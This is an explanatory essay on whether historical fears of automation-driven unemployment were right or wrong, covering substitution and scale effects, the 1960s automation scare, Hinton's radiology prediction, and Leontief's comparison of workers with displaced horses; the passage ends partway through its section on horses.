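# When fears of automation were wrong and when they were right, and what that implies for forecasts of AI and jobs

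## How a machine can raise or lower the demand for workers

Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness caused by machines rather than by a recession. People have feared it for centuries, but the broad fear that there would soon be too little work to go round has so far been wrong. Farming employed 41 percent of the American workforce in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Total US employment did not fall as a result, according to *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020), a teaching text from the St. Louis Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank.

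Others fared much worse. Britain's hand-loom weavers, who made cloth at home, lost more than half of their real wages between 1806 and 1820 (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). The United States had 27.3 million horses in 1920 and only about 3 million farm horses and mules by 1960 (Albrecht, 2026, *You are not a horse*).

The same warning was wrong for most people but right for weavers and horses. It held that a machine could do their work more cheaply and would leave them with nothing to sell. Anyone who uses this record to reason about artificial intelligence has to explain why the outcomes differed, which is hard partly because the warning has several meanings.

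### Four claims in one warning

"Machines will take the jobs" can mean that an occupation will shrink, that its pay will fall, that total employment will fall, or that average wages across the economy will fall. People switch between these meanings, though each can come true without the others.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost tasks to software, show how far employment and pay can diverge within an occupation. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) followed 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018, while computers took over much of the country's routine record-keeping.

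| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by nearly a third while their pay rose 39 percent, whereas the number of inventory clerks almost tripled while their pay fell 13 percent. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks the software took over. Accounting programs did the filing and simple arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. Scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. Autor and Thompson concede that it is also plausible that accounting clerks' jobs declined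 because businesses may have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Under either explanation, someone who correctly predicted in 1980 that the number of accounting clerks would fall would have been badly wrong to conclude that their pay would collapse.

Total employment and average wages can also move in different directions. The St. Louis Fed argues that in the long run the number of jobs roughly follows the number of people who want to work. If wages are too high for employers to hire everyone, either technology will raise productivity until employers want to hire them, or wages will fall. Falling wages would keep everyone in work but leave them poorer, so a long record of high employment does not by itself rule out a fall in wages.

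Commentators also often cite the labor share, the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital or land. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that it has fallen by roughly 6 percentage points in the United States since the early 2000s. But as Albrecht stresses, the labor share can fall even as demand for labor rises. For example, if national income doubles while labor's share drops from 60 to 45 percent, workers' total income still rises by half.

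A forecast about machines and work can be scored only if it specifies the group, the outcome and the date. The best-known number in the field comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of jobs were automatable. Many readers took the figure for a forecast of job losses, but the Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work* says the study "wasn't even a prediction". The study estimated what computers could technically do over an unspecified number of years, not how many jobs they would actually take over, so no employment statistic could show it to be right or wrong.

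Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, come closer to a testable forecast. They are "highly confident" that most adults will work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from those of today, and less certain about 2040 and 2050. Ordinary employment statistics will settle whether most adults work for a living in 2030, because that claim has a group, an outcome and a date. The claim that jobs will not be fundamentally different has no measure, so two people could look at the same labor market in 2030 and disagree about whether it came true.

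### Substitutes, complements and the scale effect

Economists usually explain why the outcomes vary so much by looking at tasks rather than jobs. A plumber diagnoses the fault, estimates the cost, orders supplies, makes the repair and explains it to the customer. A machine that does one of these tasks leaves the others to the plumber. Displacement means that a machine takes over tasks workers used to do, whether or not those workers then find other work.

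A machine is a substitute for a worker if it lowers demand for that worker, and a complement if it raises demand. Many machines are substitutes for some workers and complements to others. A tractor, for example, is a substitute for the horse and a complement to the tractor mechanic. A perfect substitute is a machine that can replace workers at the same fixed rate in every task, such as one machine for every two workers. Albrecht grants that if such a machine were on sale, any cost advantage would lead employers to switch to it entirely. Workers could keep their jobs only by matching the machine's price.

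Machines have mostly fallen well short of that, and when they do, their effect on the demand for workers depends on customers. Employers hire people because they need work done. In Albrecht's example, a restaurant hires waiters because someone must take orders and correct mistakes. If a machine makes that work cheaper, the restaurant needs fewer staff per meal, which is the substitution effect. But meals also get cheaper, so people eat out more and the restaurant has to hire again to serve them, which is the scale effect. The scale effect can be smaller or larger than the substitution effect, and we can't tell which from the machine alone.

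### A worked example

What decides it is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity sold when the price falls by one percent. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out the mechanism in two short equations. Let A be output per worker, w the wage and p the price. If firms compete hard, the price comes down to the wage cost of one unit:

p = w / A

Let D(p) be the quantity that buyers want at that price. Employment L is this quantity divided by output per worker:

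L = D(p) / A

A better machine raises A, which affects employment in two ways in the second equation. Dividing by a larger A lowers employment, but a larger A also lowers the price, which raises D(p). For a small improvement, each one percent rise in output per worker changes employment by (ε − 1) percent, where ε is the elasticity. Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose a hundred shirtmakers each earn $100 a day and make 10 shirts, so a shirt costs $10 and together they sell 1,000 a day. A new machine then lets each of them make 20. Each shirt now takes half as much labor, and its price also falls by half, to $5.

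- At an elasticity of 1.5, buyers take about 2,828 shirts. Making them needs 141 workers, a rise of about 41 percent.
- At an elasticity of 1, buyers take 2,000 shirts, and the trade still employs 100 people.
- At an elasticity of 0.5, buyers take about 1,414 shirts. Making them needs 71 workers, a fall of about 29 percent.

When the price of a shirt and the labor in it both halve, employment changes by a factor of 0.5 to the power (1 − ε), where ε is the elasticity of demand. This is 0.5, for the halved labor in each shirt, times 0.5 to the power −ε, for the growth in sales. The formula uses a power because an elasticity applies to small price changes, and a halving consists of many small changes that compound. Multiplying the 50 percent price cut by an elasticity of 1.5 would give a 75 percent rise in sales, and so 1,750 shirts and 88 workers, a loss of jobs instead of a gain.

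The machine is the same in all three cases and takes over the same number of tasks. A forecaster who studied only the machine could not tell whether a trade was about to grow by two-fifths or lose more than a quarter of its workers.

The example assumes that competition passes the whole saving on to buyers and that wages are the only cost. If cloth makes up half the price of a shirt, or the firm keeps half of the saving, the price falls only to $7.50. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by about 54 percent, which is too little to offset the halving of labor per shirt, and employment drops by 23 percent. The example also holds wages and incomes constant, which is reasonable only if the trade is a small part of the economy. Finally, it keeps the elasticity fixed. Bessen argues that elasticity tends to fall as a product gets cheaper, because a price cut brings in many new buyers when few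 people can afford shirts but hardly any once most people have enough of them.

The assumption most relevant to horses is that machines help workers but do not fully replace them. Bessen considers full replacement rare and leaves it out of the model. If a machine makes the whole shirt, labor per shirt is zero, so total labor is also zero, no matter how elastic the demand for shirts is.

### Why the amount of work is not fixed

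So far the example covers only the shirt trade. At the low elasticity, 29 people have lost their jobs there. But buyers, who used to spend $10,000 a day on shirts, now spend about $7,070, and the $2,930 they save is almost exactly the daily pay of those 29 people. If buyers spend it on things that people make by hand at the same wage, the economy as a whole has lost no jobs. If they spend it on things that machines make, their savings will support fewer jobs. The effect depends on the embodied labor in whatever they buy next, meaning all the human work in a product, including the work of its suppliers. Albrecht points out that the demand for human labor would vanish only if embodied labor reached zero in every product that anyone buys.

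Overlooking the saved money is an old error. In 1891 the British economist David Schloss named it the "theory of the Lump of Labour", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so whatever one worker does leaves less for the rest. More recently, Fortune (2026) reported on an essay from the investment firm a16z that dismisses alarm about AI and jobs as the same fallacy "with updated branding".

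It is a fallacy because employers' demand for labor depends on demand for goods and services, which grows. Higher productivity lets people buy more, and they find new things to want. Some of these wants create new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before a technology and that people do better than machines. Autor and colleagues measure something close to this by looking for job titles that appear for the first time in the US Census Bureau's index of occupations. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018, though the method also picks up titles unrelated to any machine, such as "drama therapist". Autor and Thompson cite a figure that about 60 percent of Americans at work in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They add that the new work usually goes to people other than those who lost jobs to automation. Displaced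 factory workers, for example, rarely became programmers.

Rejecting the lump of labor fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to do, does not prove that workers are safe, and the a16z essay draws that conclusion too quickly. Autor and colleagues also reject the fallacy, but they call the standard rebuttal "not as ironclad as it may appear". The amount of work can grow without limit while machines become the cheaper way of doing it. Horses lost their work to machines even though the amount of hauling was not fixed.

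The essay *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* describes a conflict between two rules, both well supported by history. When the population grows, people find new and productive things to do, and labor keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, its makers gain experience and it gets cheaper. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any work a person can, would be both a worker and a manufactured product, so the two rules lead to conflicting predictions about the price of labor.

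Acemoglu and Johnson worry instead about pay. The wage an employer will offer depends on marginal productivity, the value one more worker would add, and a machine can lower this while raising average output per worker. A warehouse full of robots ships a lot per employee but might ship hardly any more if it hired another. New tasks help because they give the additional worker something useful to do.

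These mechanisms leave room for three views of what the historical record means for AI. The first is that AI will displace many tasks without causing lasting joblessness, because past alarms about machines and jobs proved wrong for reasons that still apply: cheaper production frees money for other purchases, and new tasks keep appearing. The second, which the economist Wassily Leontief put forward in 1983, is that people can lose their work as horses did, once machines do nearly everything people do for less than it costs to keep a person alive and able to work. The third is that the hand-loom weavers are the closer precedent, and that total employment may well hold up while particular groups of workers lose most of their income, many of them for the rest of their working lives.

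## The view that alarms about machines and jobs keep failing

*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015) is the fullest defense of the first view, that AI will displace many tasks without causing lasting joblessness. The economists Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth trace the worry back to the eighteenth century and conclude that predictions of widespread technological unemployment were mostly wrong.

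Some able people made those predictions. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, had long held that machinery benefited everyone, but in 1821 he wrote that it could "render the population redundant". He believed that employers paid wages out of a limited fund of capital, so whatever they spent on a machine left less for hiring. But he thought machines would make workers redundant only in special circumstances, and he expected higher productivity to bring more saving and eventually more demand for labor.

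Mass joblessness never came, and Mokyr and colleagues think the reasons are well understood. The machines of the early nineteenth century could do only a limited number of human tasks, and factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also created new products, and whole industries grew up around them. The children of a displaced weaver could become engineers or telegraph operators. The economists of the time foresaw almost none of these developments.

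That last point makes the argument stronger than a tally of failed predictions, because a forecaster can look up the jobs that a machine threatens but not the jobs that don't exist yet. Forecasts based on a list of present occupations will therefore tend to be too gloomy. Mokyr and colleagues add that alarm often spreads when growth is weak, as it did in the 1930s, the 1970s and the years after 2008. People then blame machines for unemployment that has other causes.

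They don't claim the change was painless. By one estimate they cite, British real wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30 percent above their level in the 1780s, so many laborers lived out their working lives before the gains arrived. They also think some groups may need the government to supplement their wages this time. But they call incurable long-term technological unemployment "highly unlikely."

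### Keynes and the Depression

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous. Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, called it a new disease, caused by people finding ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. But he thought it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that in a hundred years people in the advanced countries would be four to eight times better off, and suggested they might share the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks.

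With four years to go, workers are nowhere near the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted, and the economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, calls the prediction "far off the mark". But Keynes had the direction right. Mokyr and colleagues cite figures of about 2,950 hours a year for the average worker in the industrialized West in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. A fifteen-hour week would be less than 800 hours a year.

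This fall in hours complicates the optimists' record. If people in 1998 had still worked 2,950 hours a year, about half as many of them could have done the same amount of work. The number of jobs kept up with the population partly because people worked fewer hours in each job. That is a good outcome when everyone gets some of the free time, but in the United States it was shared unevenly. Between 1965 and 2003, people who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week, while college graduates gained less than one.

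American economists argued throughout the Depression over whether machines were causing unemployment. In 1935 Ewan Clague, who later headed the government's labor statistics bureau, wrote that machines would keep displacing workers faster than employers could reabsorb them. He added that "age and death" would eventually remove the surplus of older workers. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Labor Department, wrote in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines" and blamed a price system that was failing to create new jobs.

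Events supported Lonigan over Clague, who had mistaken the effects of a depression for a lasting trend. Wartime spending revived demand, employers hired again, and by 1953 unemployment was down to 2.9 percent, according to *Technology and the American Economy*, a 1966 report by the federal National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress.

Some of the worry in those years was about tractors and other farm machinery, and the pessimists were right about those. By the commission's count, the number of American farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Farm productivity was growing by 5.7 percent a year while farm output grew by only 1.4 percent, so farms needed fewer people every year. At that pace, the labor needed for a given harvest falls to a quarter in 25 years, which is close to what Keynes had predicted for farming. The commission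 thought that those who left farming through education did well, but that too many of the rest, with poor rural schooling and often facing racial discrimination, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

### The automation scare of 1960 to 1966

US unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961, while computers and self-regulating machines were spreading through offices and factories. Kennedy (1960) told trade unionists in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention* that automation was already threatening to destroy thousands of jobs and wipe out entire plants.

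Kennedy was still worried as president. In February 1962, a reporter asked him about a Labor Department estimate that machines replaced about 1.8 million jobholders a year. Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that the country had to find 25,000 new jobs every week for ten years to employ both displaced workers and people entering the workforce. He called full employment in an age of automation "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties". He also said the economy could absorb the 1.8 million if it was moving forward, a condition that turned out to matter a great deal.

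The two numbers are inconsistent, since 25,000 jobs a week is 1.3 million a year, not 1.8 million. Even 1.8 million was less alarming than it sounded. By the commission's count, at least 8 million Americans changed jobs in 1964, and 14.1 million were out of work at some point that year, in a labor force that averaged 74 million.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) went much further than Kennedy. Its members, among them the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum that March about cybernation, their term for combining computers with self-regulating machines. They declared that the industrial system was "no longer viable" and that a permanent class of poor and jobless people was forming. They wrote that private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if automation spread through services as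 many expected. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income, whether or not they worked.

They had evidence:

- Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the usual rate.
- Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent all decade, and they estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count.
- Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, they credited private industry with producing only about 200,000 by its own efforts.

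The government had just cut taxes to get people spending. Unemployment fell from 5.4 percent at the beginning of 1964 to about 4 percent by early 1966, and employment grew by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965.

By then the commission, which Congress had created in August 1964 to study automation, was ready to report. Its fourteen members included union leaders and company executives. One of them, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The commission blamed unemployment on weak demand. For the unemployment rate to hold steady, output has to grow at the combined rate of productivity and the labor force, minus any fall in working hours. The commission expected productivity to grow by 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by 1.9 percent, with hours falling by perhaps 0.4 percent, so output would have to grow by about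 4.3 percent. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 percent a year. The commission estimated that another 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have kept unemployment from rising in those years.

The Ad Hoc Committee also overestimated the machines' effect on productivity. Outside farming, output per hour grew by 2 percent a year before the end of the Second World War and by 2.5 percent a year after it, which was an improvement but too small to mark a new era of production. The committee's evidence of faster growth came from three years that began in a recession, and output per hour usually jumps in a recovery as firms put idle capacity back to use.

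The committee also argued that people without a high school diploma would become unemployable, however much spending rose. It cited Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz, who had said that new machines had, on average, skills equal to a high school diploma. One of the memorandum's signers, in Commentary's *Automation and the State*, likewise argued that years of strong growth had brought no new jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. But during the boom, in 1965, the unemployment rate of people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent, while that of college graduates barely moved, from 1.5 to 1.4 percent. The commission compared the labor market to a queue in which employers start with the workers they like best and reach the least educated, at the back, only when they need a lot of people.

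The Vietnam War was adding to demand by then, and the Ad Hoc Committee had warned that military and space spending was propping up employment. That is a fair objection to the 1966 figures, but it can't explain why American employment has more than doubled in the sixty years since.

But the jobs came back after the government had acted, so this failed alarm is poor evidence that an economy adjusts by itself. The commission called the earlier unemployment "the consequence of passive public policy". It went too far, though, when it declared in advance that any future rise in unemployment would be the fault of policy and not of technology, because no evidence could count against that claim.

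Both the committee and the commission recognized that some groups did lose. Coal mining employment fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1954, and whole mining communities in Appalachia declined with it. Lumbermen and railroad workers were hurt too. Black workers fared especially badly because many left mechanizing farms for cities just as factories were cutting the less skilled jobs they could have taken. In 1964 the unemployment rate of nonwhite Americans was 9.8 percent, about twice the rate for whites.

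### From the end of work to 47 percent of jobs

In a 1995 book that Mokyr and colleagues discuss, the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years the world would need as little as 2 percent of its workforce to produce everything people demanded. In 2025, billions of people were still working. The prediction was far off because it depended on demand staying more or less fixed and machines being able to meet nearly all of it.

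Many readers mistook Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate, that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation, for a forecast of job losses, and that forecast failed. US payroll employment rose from about 136 million in 2013 to more than 155 million in 2024. These readers assumed that any job a computer could do would disappear, without asking whether employers would find the switch worthwhile or what new jobs might appear. Such estimates can still help identify which occupations are most exposed. Mokyr and colleagues accept that studies of existing jobs can be useful in this way, but point out that they offer much less insight into the jobs to come.

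### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would outperform radiologists within five years. In the full remark, quoted in The New Republic, he allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction about how well a machine would perform from his advice about whether anyone should enter the profession.

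The ten years were up in 2026, and the advice has turned out badly. The United States has about 10 percent more active radiologists than it had a decade ago, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9 percent in a year to $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026, 1,470 radiologist jobs had been open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that official forecasters expect radiology jobs to grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

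Some of the evidence people cite about demand for radiologists is about other workers. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones and his coauthor (2026) point to a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners but do not interpret the results, so the shortage is a sign of strong demand for scans and only indirectly of demand for radiologists.

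Hinton mistook one task, image analysis, for the radiologist's whole job. Radiologists also consult other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. In 2025 he said he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work alongside AI. He also didn't account for demand. Radiology caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging cheaper and faster, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and partly because Americans were getting older and more of them had insurance.

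None of this shows whether the machine reads scans better than a radiologist does, because other things protect the profession. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be held responsible for a diagnosis that an AI missed. Lawmakers could change both. A residency also often takes five or six years, so the supply of radiologists can't respond quickly to demand, and some of their high pay reflects the shortage. The case is good evidence that a machine's skill at a task is a poor guide to employment ten years later, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do all of a radiologist's work and the law allowed it.

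The people most clearly harmed so far may be those who believed Hinton. The doctor in training who wrote the New Republic piece knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. One Texas radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of replacement may discourage medical students and worsen the shortage.

### How much a run of failures should reassure us

Five waves of alarm, in the 1810s and 1820s, the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1990s and the 2010s, have now passed without lasting mass unemployment. A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century gives a rough idea of what such a count is worth. Suppose we begin with no idea how often these alarms come true, so that every rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next one comes true is

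1 / (n + 2)

For five failures, that is one in seven, or about 14 percent. Dividing the same history into twenty alarms would give about 5 percent, but the extra alarms would not be independent. Keynes and Clague, for example, were writing about the same Depression.

The exact figure depends on an arbitrary starting point, so I would not rely on it. Still, it leaves a risk that most people would want to insure against, even though it assumes that AI is like earlier machines, which is the assumption most favorable to the optimists. Another problem with counting is that if machines ever did take over most work, it would probably happen only once, and anyone who argued from past failures the year before would have been right every time until then.

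The reasons these alarms failed are more informative than the number that failed. Clague and the Ad Hoc Committee were wrong mainly because spending recovered. We can learn about slumps from their mistakes, but little about a machine that could do most jobs, because no such machine existed. Slumps don't explain every failed alarm, since Hinton raised his when US unemployment was below 5 percent.

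Mokyr and colleagues' explanation for the nineteenth century, that machines could do only a limited number of human activities, may not apply to later machines, as they acknowledge. Early machines replaced strength and dexterity but could not reason, compare, read or make snap decisions. If future machines can, Mokyr and colleagues find it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* says more bluntly that machines used to substitute for backs and hands and now substitute for brains. Wirtz's comparison with a high school diploma was absurd for the computers of 1964 but no longer sounds so.

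Mokyr and colleagues reply that most workers will still have useful tasks because of comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up the least other output to do a task. They call the idea that machines could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in everything "nonsensical." They are right that, by definition, nobody can have a comparative advantage in every task. But a machine could have an absolute advantage in everything, meaning it was better at every task. People would then still have useful work, but comparative advantage does not guarantee that it would pay enough to live on.

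They also expect new products to bring occupations that nobody can imagine today. In the past, people got most of that new work because machines couldn't do it. Two signers of the 1964 memorandum, the economist Robert Theobald and the Detroit auto worker James Boggs, objected in a footnote that machines, rather than people, would fill the new openings. They were wrong about the computers of their day. If an AI system could learn a new occupation as fast as a person and do it for less, new occupations would no longer protect workers, and forecasters could learn little from two centuries of failed alarms.

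The record is most useful against predictions with short deadlines. A prediction that an occupation will be gone in five years raises the questions of what else those workers do, whether cheaper output will bring in more customers, and whether the law requires a person to do the job. Mokyr and colleagues end with a saying of the engineer Roy Amara, that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Hinton's five-year prediction fits the first error well, but its failure shouldn't be too comforting, because people may still be underestimating the long-run effect. The number of horses in the United States, for example, collapsed only after most of a century of railroads.

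## The view that people can be displaced as horses were

The number of horses kept rising through most of the nineteenth century while railways spread. Then cars, trucks and tractors made nearly all working horses unnecessary within about fifty years. People who hold this view think human workers could become unnecessary too. They accept that past alarms about machines and jobs were mostly wrong, but point out that alarms about horses were also wrong before one proved right.

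### What Leontief wrote and when

Most writers trace the comparison to Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, but they disagree about when he made it and often misquote him. Edwards (2026), in *Humans could go the way of horses*, explains that the popular wording shortens a sentence from 1983. Porter (2016), in *Jobs threatened by machines*, dates the remark 35 years earlier, to about 1981. Other writers cite a 1982 essay in Scientific American, and one gives 1966 without naming a text from that year.

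Leontief (1979) was already writing about horses and tractors in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, an article that grew out of testimony to Congress on May 9 of that year (Joint Economic Committee, 1979). He used the example to show that output per worker can mislead. If farmers replace 90 of their 100 horses with tractors and bring in the same harvest, the harvest per horse is ten times as large. By the usual measure, horses have become ten times as productive, even as farmers are getting rid of them. But he added that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote.

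Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes long passages of the 1982 essay, and the only horses in them are a team on an Iowa farm. Leontief (1983) made the full argument a year later, in a chapter of *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) has reprinted. He wrote that people's role as the chief input to production was "bound to diminish", just as the role of horses in farming had shrunk before tractors eliminated it. That April he added in a newsletter that getting rid of horses had caused no political problem, "since horses don't vote". The argument people remember therefore dates from 1983, though the comparison had been made by 1979.

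The popular version of Leontief's argument leaves out two qualifications. He was writing about workers who follow specific instructions, and he thought a machine could in principle replace any of them. He also made an exception for creative imagination, though he gave no reason why machines would never have it. That exception would not have protected many jobs, because he thought society valued the imagination of only a few outstanding people.

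### The argument step by step

Leontief explained why earlier machines had been good for workers in much the same way as Mokyr and colleagues. Engines replaced muscle, but people had to control the engines, which took more and more mental skill, and wages rose. He expected computers to reverse this because they were taking over the mental work too.

Economists usually said that a worker who lost one job would find another, perhaps after retraining. Leontief replied that nobody could promise this to horses that had lost their work on farms and roads. He thought lower wages might keep people employed for a while, just as cutting horses' oats might delay their replacement by tractors. But tractors would keep improving, and horses need a minimum amount of food. He agreed that people were spending more of their income on services, which created jobs. But he thought this shift would slow once services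 made up 60, 70 or even 90 percent of output, while computers went on taking over service work.

Leontief's argument about services is the weakest of these. Services' share of output can't exceed 100 percent, but people can keep finding new services to buy long after that share has stopped rising. Conversable Economist similarly objects that the 1982 essay says very little about new industries. *The Race Between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) quotes an interview in which Leontief said he did "not see that new industries can employ everybody who wants a job". Forecasters have rarely foreseen such jobs, so his failure to see them was weak evidence that they would not appear.

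Later writers have made the argument more general, and it no longer depends on what Leontief thought about services. It has three premises:

1. No economic law guarantees that a factor of production, meaning anything producers use to make goods and services, will earn enough to live on.
2. A machine can come to do all the tasks that a factor does for a living, including any new ones.
3. The machine can come to do them for less than the factor's upkeep cost, which is what it costs to keep a horse or a person alive and able to work.

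If all three hold, employers will eventually have no reason to keep the horse or pay the person a living wage. Suppose a horse plows an acre a day and costs 40 cents a day to keep. If a tractor plows an acre for 60 cents, the horse's work is worth up to 60 cents a day to the farmer, so the horse is worth keeping. If tractors improve until they plow an acre for 30 cents, the horse's work is worth at most 30 cents a day. The horse plows as well as before, but the farmer would now lose money by keeping it, even if it came free.

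Horses are good evidence that no economic law protects every factor of production from displacement, because such a law would have protected them. Equitable Growth makes this point by rewriting Mokyr and colleagues' reassurance about workers so that it promises useful tasks to "most horses". Any argument that workers will still have useful tasks is incomplete if it would have applied equally well to horses in 1900.

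Some people argue that there will always be work for humans because human wants are unlimited. The MIT economists Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that people's demand for transport has grown enormously over the past century without creating more work for horses.

The other two premises are about what machines can do and what they cost, and the history of horses can't show that these premises hold for people. Some AI developers expect to build the machine that the argument requires. OpenAI's charter describes its goal as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI was a general substitute for human labor and not just for particular jobs. Developers have products to sell, so these statements are better evidence of their plans than of what they will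 achieve. Systems that met OpenAI's goal could also still leave some work for people, and horses did well for decades on the work that railways left them.

### How horses survived canals and railways

The great age of canal building began in England around 1750. A horse could pull about fifty times as much cargo in a boat as in a cart, and some observers concluded that transport would soon need far fewer horses. Their reasoning was plausible for any one route, where traffic would have had to grow fiftyfold to keep the same number of horses busy, and it is hard to tell whether it did. But cheaper transport greatly increased the amount of goods people moved, and the total number of horses held steady or grew.

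Railways looked more dangerous because a locomotive replaced the horse instead of helping it pull more. In 1831 the owner of a coach service predicted "annihilation". He was right about coaches that competed directly with trains. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one did by 1833.

He would have been wrong about horses in general. Railways made long journeys cheaper, so more people and goods travelled, and horses carried them to and from the stations. The number of horses working in British transport roughly quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The locomotive was a substitute for the coach horse but a complement to the cart horse, and horses gained much more work to and from stations than they lost on the coach roads.

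Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. The human population grew more slowly. In England the number of horses also rose, but the number per person fell as people moved to towns.

Cheaper transport led customers to buy more of it, and the new technology created tasks that it could not do itself. Economists use the same two mechanisms to explain why machines have not caused lasting joblessness among people. Both kept up demand for horses as long as machines could not do some of the hauling.

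### The collapse

Vehicles with internal combustion engines could eventually go almost anywhere a horse could. A truck could collect goods at the farm and deliver them to a shop, so horses were no longer needed for the short trips at either end of the journey. Tractors took longer to replace horses in the fields because early models could do only some of the work.

Figures for the fall in horse numbers often differ because writers count different animals. The American figures below come from Olmstead and Rhode (2001), *Reshaping the Landscape*.

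| Animals counted | Earlier number | Later number | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US horses and mules on farms, all ages | 26.7 million in 1918 (peak) | Under 3 million in 1960 | About 89 percent |
| US horses off farms | 3.45 million in 1910 | 0.38 million in 1925 | 89 percent |
| British working horses | 3.25 million in 1901 (peak) | Under 2 million in 1924 | At least 38 percent |

Albrecht's figure of 27.3 million American horses in 1920 is higher than the peak number on farms, so it probably includes animals in towns. Commonweal gives about 20 million for 1915 and 4.5 million for 1959, a fall of 78 percent. By either count, more than three-quarters of the animals disappeared.

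Horse numbers fell much faster in towns than on farms. Horses kept off farms declined by 89 percent in 15 years, while farm horses and mules took 42 years to decline as much. City streets in 1925 were a poor guide to how soon farms would give up horses, since most American farms kept horses or mules for another 25 years.

The number of farm animals old enough to work (aged three and over) peaked at 20.7 million in 1923, five years after the total number did. Farmers must therefore have been raising fewer young replacements while the number of working animals was still rising. If something similar happened to people, hiring of beginners might fall first, while total employment could look healthy for years.

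Few of the displaced horses went to slaughter at first. In 1940 federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000 of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor and didn't replace them. The human population does not shrink to match employers' demand, so a comparable fall in demand for workers would lead to low pay or joblessness instead.

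The United States still had 5.3 million horses in 1999, more than in 1960, but people kept almost all of them for recreation.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1900

Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine an economist of the early 1900s dismissing worries that horses would be displaced as the "lump of equine labor fallacy". In 1900, that economist could have cited more than a century of failed alarms. Canals and railways had not made horses redundant, and the number of horses had kept growing every decade even though the telegraph had put the Pony Express out of business.

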